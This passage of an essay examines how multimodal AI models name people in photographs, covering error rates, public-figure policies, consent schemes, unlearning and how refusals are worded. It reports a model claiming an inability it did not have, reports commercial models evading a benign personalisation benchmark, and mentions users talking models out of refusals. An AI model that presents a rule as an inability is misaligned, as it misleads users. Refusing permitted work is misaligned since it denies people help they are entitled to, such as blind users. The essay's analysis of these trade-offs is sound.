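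$$\text{share of false names} = \frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p)+rp}$$

The mix of photographs matters as much as the model. With *r* kept at 90%, the share of false names is:

| Photographs showing public figures | 1% of strangers misnamed | 0.1% of strangers misnamed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 52% | 10% |
| 5% | 17% | 2% |
| 50% | 1% | 0.1% |

The same model could be good enough for a press archive and useless for street photography.

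These calculations leave out the 5,000 public figures whom the model doesn't name correctly. If it gave them all wrong names, the share of wrong names would rise from 17% to 24% in the main example, and from 2% to 12% at the lower error rate. ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities* reported one such mistake, in which GPT-4 gave a famous technology executive the wrong name.

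The assumed rates may also be hard to achieve together. In Rubab and colleagues' test, CLIP named 55.5% of listed people correctly at a 1% error rate on strangers. If 55.5% replaces the assumed 90%, about 26% of the names would be false. Current chatbots may do much better, but the celebrity tests described earlier don't measure how often they misname strangers.

A developer can reduce the problem by having the model name someone only when the match is strong, but the model will then miss more celebrities. To keep false names below 1% in the main example, the model could misname no more than about one stranger in 2,100. To be reasonably confident that the model met that standard, a tester would need to find no false names in roughly 6,300 photographs of strangers.

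Many of the remaining errors would be harmless. If a chatbot mistakes a user's uncle for a film star, the user will recognize the mistake. Errors are most dangerous when the user doesn't know the person and the picture shows something discreditable, such as a theft or a riot. A developer could reasonably set a stricter standard for those pictures or refuse them altogether.

### Archives, image descriptions and newsrooms

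A film archive is the easiest case for a public-figures rule because most faces in its collection belong to performers, and an archivist can check a suggested name against a cast list before adding it to the catalogue. The check matters because other catalogues and search engines may copy a mistake.

The person who publishes a picture on a website usually knows who is in it. An image description such as "a man at a lectern" leaves out the main point of a news photograph, but an editor can give the model the name and ask it to write the description. Refusing to use that name makes the description worse without keeping anything secret.

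When journalists receive a picture from an unknown source, a name from a model could save them hours, but they should treat it only as a lead to check against other photographs and witnesses. News pictures also show many people who aren't clearly public figures, such as protesters, victims and suspects.

### Who decides who is public?

A woman with 20,000 followers is harder to classify as public or private than a head of state or an actor. She has chosen to show her face to the public, but she may use a pseudonym, and a model could reveal the legal name she has kept private. A careful rule might allow the model to give only the name she performs under.

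The simplest policy would let a model name anyone it recognises. Who counts as a public figure would then depend on the training data. A model can sometimes learn a face from a few captioned pictures, so a crime victim or a local councillor could become "public" without having sought attention. The policy would also reproduce regional gaps in whom models recognise.

A developer could instead write a list of roles, such as ministers, members of parliament and leading actors in released films. That would be more predictable, and people could object to particular entries. But a list written in California may omit stars from other countries, and some famous people won't fit any listed role. For them, somebody has to decide how many followers or newspaper profiles are enough, and people will disagree about the number.

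Fame also depends on where a person is. A singer who is famous in Seoul may be able to shop unnoticed in Lima. Her name tells a user in Seoul nothing new, but a user in Lima may learn from it that the stranger in the next queue is rich and famous. A model that names her everywhere removes her anonymity abroad, but one that names her only in Korea withholds her name from the users most likely to need it for an innocent purpose, such as identifying the star of a foreign film.

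A model may also recognise people who have left public life, because it keeps the associations it learned in training. For example, it may recognise a former child actor who has worked as a nurse for 20 years. Naming her in a still from her old film seems harmless, but naming her in a picture taken outside her hospital last week is harder to justify.

This suggests judging the picture as well as the person. *Contextual Identity Laundering*, a 2026 post about Claude on the forum LessWrong, proposes that the model help when an image clearly comes from public media or a public event, and decline when the picture lacks that context or the request suggests surveillance or harassment. This rule works well for the clinic waiting room, because a film star there isn't in a public role.

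The weakness of relying on a public setting is that private people attend public events too. A photograph of a film premiere includes the star, but also a waiter and several hundred spectators. The model would have to determine whether a particular person has a public role in the scene, which is harder than determining whether the scene is public. A user can also crop the picture or lie about where it came from. Still, a wrong decision about the setting matters less if the person must also be very well known for the model to name them.

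ID Tech Wire reported that OpenAI was considering an arrangement similar to Google's, which lets well-known people opt out of recognition. An opt-out would help the former child actor if she knew about it. Politicians might use it to make embarrassing pictures harder to trace, so a developer would probably need exceptions for people in office.

### Names from captions and other clues

A developer might try to avoid deciding who counts as famous by letting the model name people only from context clues. If the name is on the lectern, anyone who can read could learn it, so the model only saves the user some effort. The same rule lets the model name a painted saint from his keys and a footballer from the name on his shirt.

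The person in a photograph may not care whether the model got their name from their face or from something else in the picture. If a man at a bus stop has a name badge on his jacket, the badge identifies him more reliably than his face would.

The LessWrong pilot tested Claude Opus 4.6 on five photographs of public figures. Claude generally declined to recognise faces, but used details such as clothing and signs of an event to work out who some of the people were. It failed on two pictures that had little context. Five pictures and one model are too few to establish how Claude usually behaves, but the result illustrates why a rule against recognising faces doesn't necessarily keep people anonymous.

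One reply is to distinguish reading a name from inferring one. A model could read aloud a caption, a badge or an envelope, which is especially useful to blind people, but refuse to combine several clues or search the web to identify a private person. This would keep most of the benefit. It would also withhold the actor's name unless a caption on the film still gave it, since working out the name from a title and a role takes an inference. A developer could allow that inference for released films, but would then be relying on a judgment about fame again.

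A user also can't easily tell whether a model has ignored the face. A developer could check by swapping faces, as Bao and colleagues did, but a model that relied entirely on context would then name the wrong person.

### People who have agreed

If a model names only people who have consented, the decision belongs to the person who bears the risk, and no one else has to judge whether she is famous. An online personality can agree to be recognized because it brings her viewers, or refuse because she has a stalker.

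But someone can agree to appear in a photograph without agreeing to be named. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) cites a survey in which bystanders' consent preferences differed between recording, identification and inference. It also describes SITARA, a system that blurs every face by default and encrypts the original. A trusted service can restore the face if the person consents.

*BLINDSPOT* (2025) describes a way for bystanders to signal directly to a camera whether its software should blur or reveal their faces. One version requires no equipment, while others use a cheap light or a more expensive radio tag. The researchers say a serious weakness is that someone nearby can signal in another person's place, either as an attack or by accident in a crowd.

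Signals like these work only when the person is present, so they can't help with a picture from last year. To recognise people who have agreed to be named, the developer would need a gallery of their faces and would have to compare every uploaded face with it. The developer could delete the data when there was no match, but strangers would still be scanned without their agreement.

Requiring consent also gives powerful people too much control. A minister photographed at a secret meeting has a strong motive to refuse, even though the public has a good reason to know who he is. Consent therefore suits private people and minor celebrities better than heads of state.

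The most promising use is on a much smaller scale, where a user introduces a few friends and the model recognises them later. *MMPB* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 23 models do this. The researchers introduced a person, animal, object or character through reference pictures or a written description, with a placeholder instead of a name. They then asked the model whether that subject appeared in a new picture, or what the person would probably like. The benchmark covers 111 subjects and just over 10,000 questions.

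All the commercial models except Gemini gave evasive answers, mostly when the subject was a person. The highest count was 2,237 evasive answers to 7,501 questions, about 30%. The real number may be higher, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet often described the picture instead of refusing outright, and the team didn't count those replies.

The average scores fit this pattern. These are the results before any further conversation:

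| Task | Open models | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising people | 74.3% | 68.9% |
| Judging what a person would like | 52.8% | 37.0% |
| Recognising animals | 69.2% | 73.4% |
| Recognising objects | 75.7% | 79.1% |

The commercial models did better with animals and objects but worse with people. These averages are rough because there were only five commercial models and their scores varied widely. Kim and colleagues conclude that developers should reconsider the balance between safety and personalisation.

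Refusing this task can protect someone even though the user supplied the label and the model revealed no name. A stalker could provide two photographs of a woman and ask which of a thousand other pictures show her. A blind man who wants to find his sister in the family album would ask the same thing, and the model could not distinguish the two requests. Some models may also have refused because most of the people in the test came from film portraits, so the the task looked like recognising an actor rather than a user's friend.

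An app could distinguish a blind man who wants to recognise his sister from a stalker by asking the sister to confirm on her own phone before it recognises her. It could also keep her reference pictures on his device and let her withdraw later. This wouldn't stop a stalker who used an open model, but a commercial developer could offer blind users a useful service without opening it to everyone with a stranger's photograph.

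### Removing the names

Removing the association between a face and a name from a model's weights appeals to anyone who doubts that refusals will hold. Users can sometimes persuade a model to drop a refusal, but no prompt can recover an association that the weights no longer contain. Removal also protects people after a developer releases the weights and can no longer control the model's instructions.

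Removing the link between a face and a name is hard to do thoroughly for a head of state, who appears in an enormous number of captioned pictures. It would also make a model worse at describing news and history, and context clues could still lead it to the name. Once the link is gone, the model may guess a name instead of responding that it can't identify the person. Someone with access to the weights can also restore the link by fine-tuning the model.

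These are good reasons not to remove every name, but they matter less for someone who asks to be forgotten. The online personality may appear in only a few dozen captioned pictures, and removing her name would hardly affect the model's general knowledge. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors*, the 2023 unlearning paper mentioned earlier, offers a technical starting point. The developer would still need her name and some photographs to check that the removal had worked, and would have to repeat the process for each new model.

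She would also have to know that the model recognises her. Hintersdorf and colleagues' test could help her find out, if the developer let her run it. Without that access, the service would mainly benefit people with lawyers and publicists.

### "I won't" or "I can't"?

A model that follows a rule against naming people can present its refusal as a choice or as an inability. Anthropic's "face blind" instructions, which the software developer Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, told Claude to present the refusal as an inability.

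There is a privacy argument for having a model always claim that it can't name the person in a photograph. Suppose it instead replies "I won't name her" when it recognises a woman and "I don't know" when it doesn't. A stalker who gets the first reply learns that she is well enough known to be worth searching for. The same reply in both cases wouldn't reveal this.

But a developer can prevent the leak without having the model say anything false. The model can say "I don't name people from their faces, even if I might recognise them", which is true whether the photograph shows a film star or a stranger. Under a public-figures rule, it could say that it names only widely known people and isn't naming anyone in this picture. That is true both for a stranger and for a minor personality it recognises.

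If a model says "I can't" when it is refusing, a blind user may retake the photograph in better light, perhaps several times, when asking a friend might help more. Saying "I won't" makes it clear that a better picture wouldn't help, and it lets researchers count refusals separately from failures of recognition.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) supports the more candid wording in general terms. It tells models to be explicit when they can't fulfil an instruction, and promises ChatGPT's users transparency about important rules and the reasons for them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that people need to understand how and why AI treats them as it does, so they can question unfair treatment. A rule disguised as a technical limitation is hard to question, though neither document settles how to refuse a request about a face.

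In early tests of how GPT-4V refused to draw unsupported conclusions about people, OpenAI counted only short refusals as correct, and their share rose from 7.5% to 50%. A short refusal can still be candid, because one sentence is enough to give the reason.

Developers should write a fixed explanation for a model to give when it refuses to name someone, rather than leave it to work out the reason itself. In one conversation in the LessWrong pilot, Claude first said that it couldn't recognise faces, then called the restriction a matter of safety policy. It wasn't necessarily trying to deceive, since a model may be unable to tell reliably whether it could have named someone. A fixed explanation would avoid that confusion, and the model could keep "I don't know" for people it is allowed to name but doesn't recognise.

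In its reported answer about the religious artwork, ChatGPT said "I won't", which at least made it clear to the user that the obstacle was a rule they could dispute.
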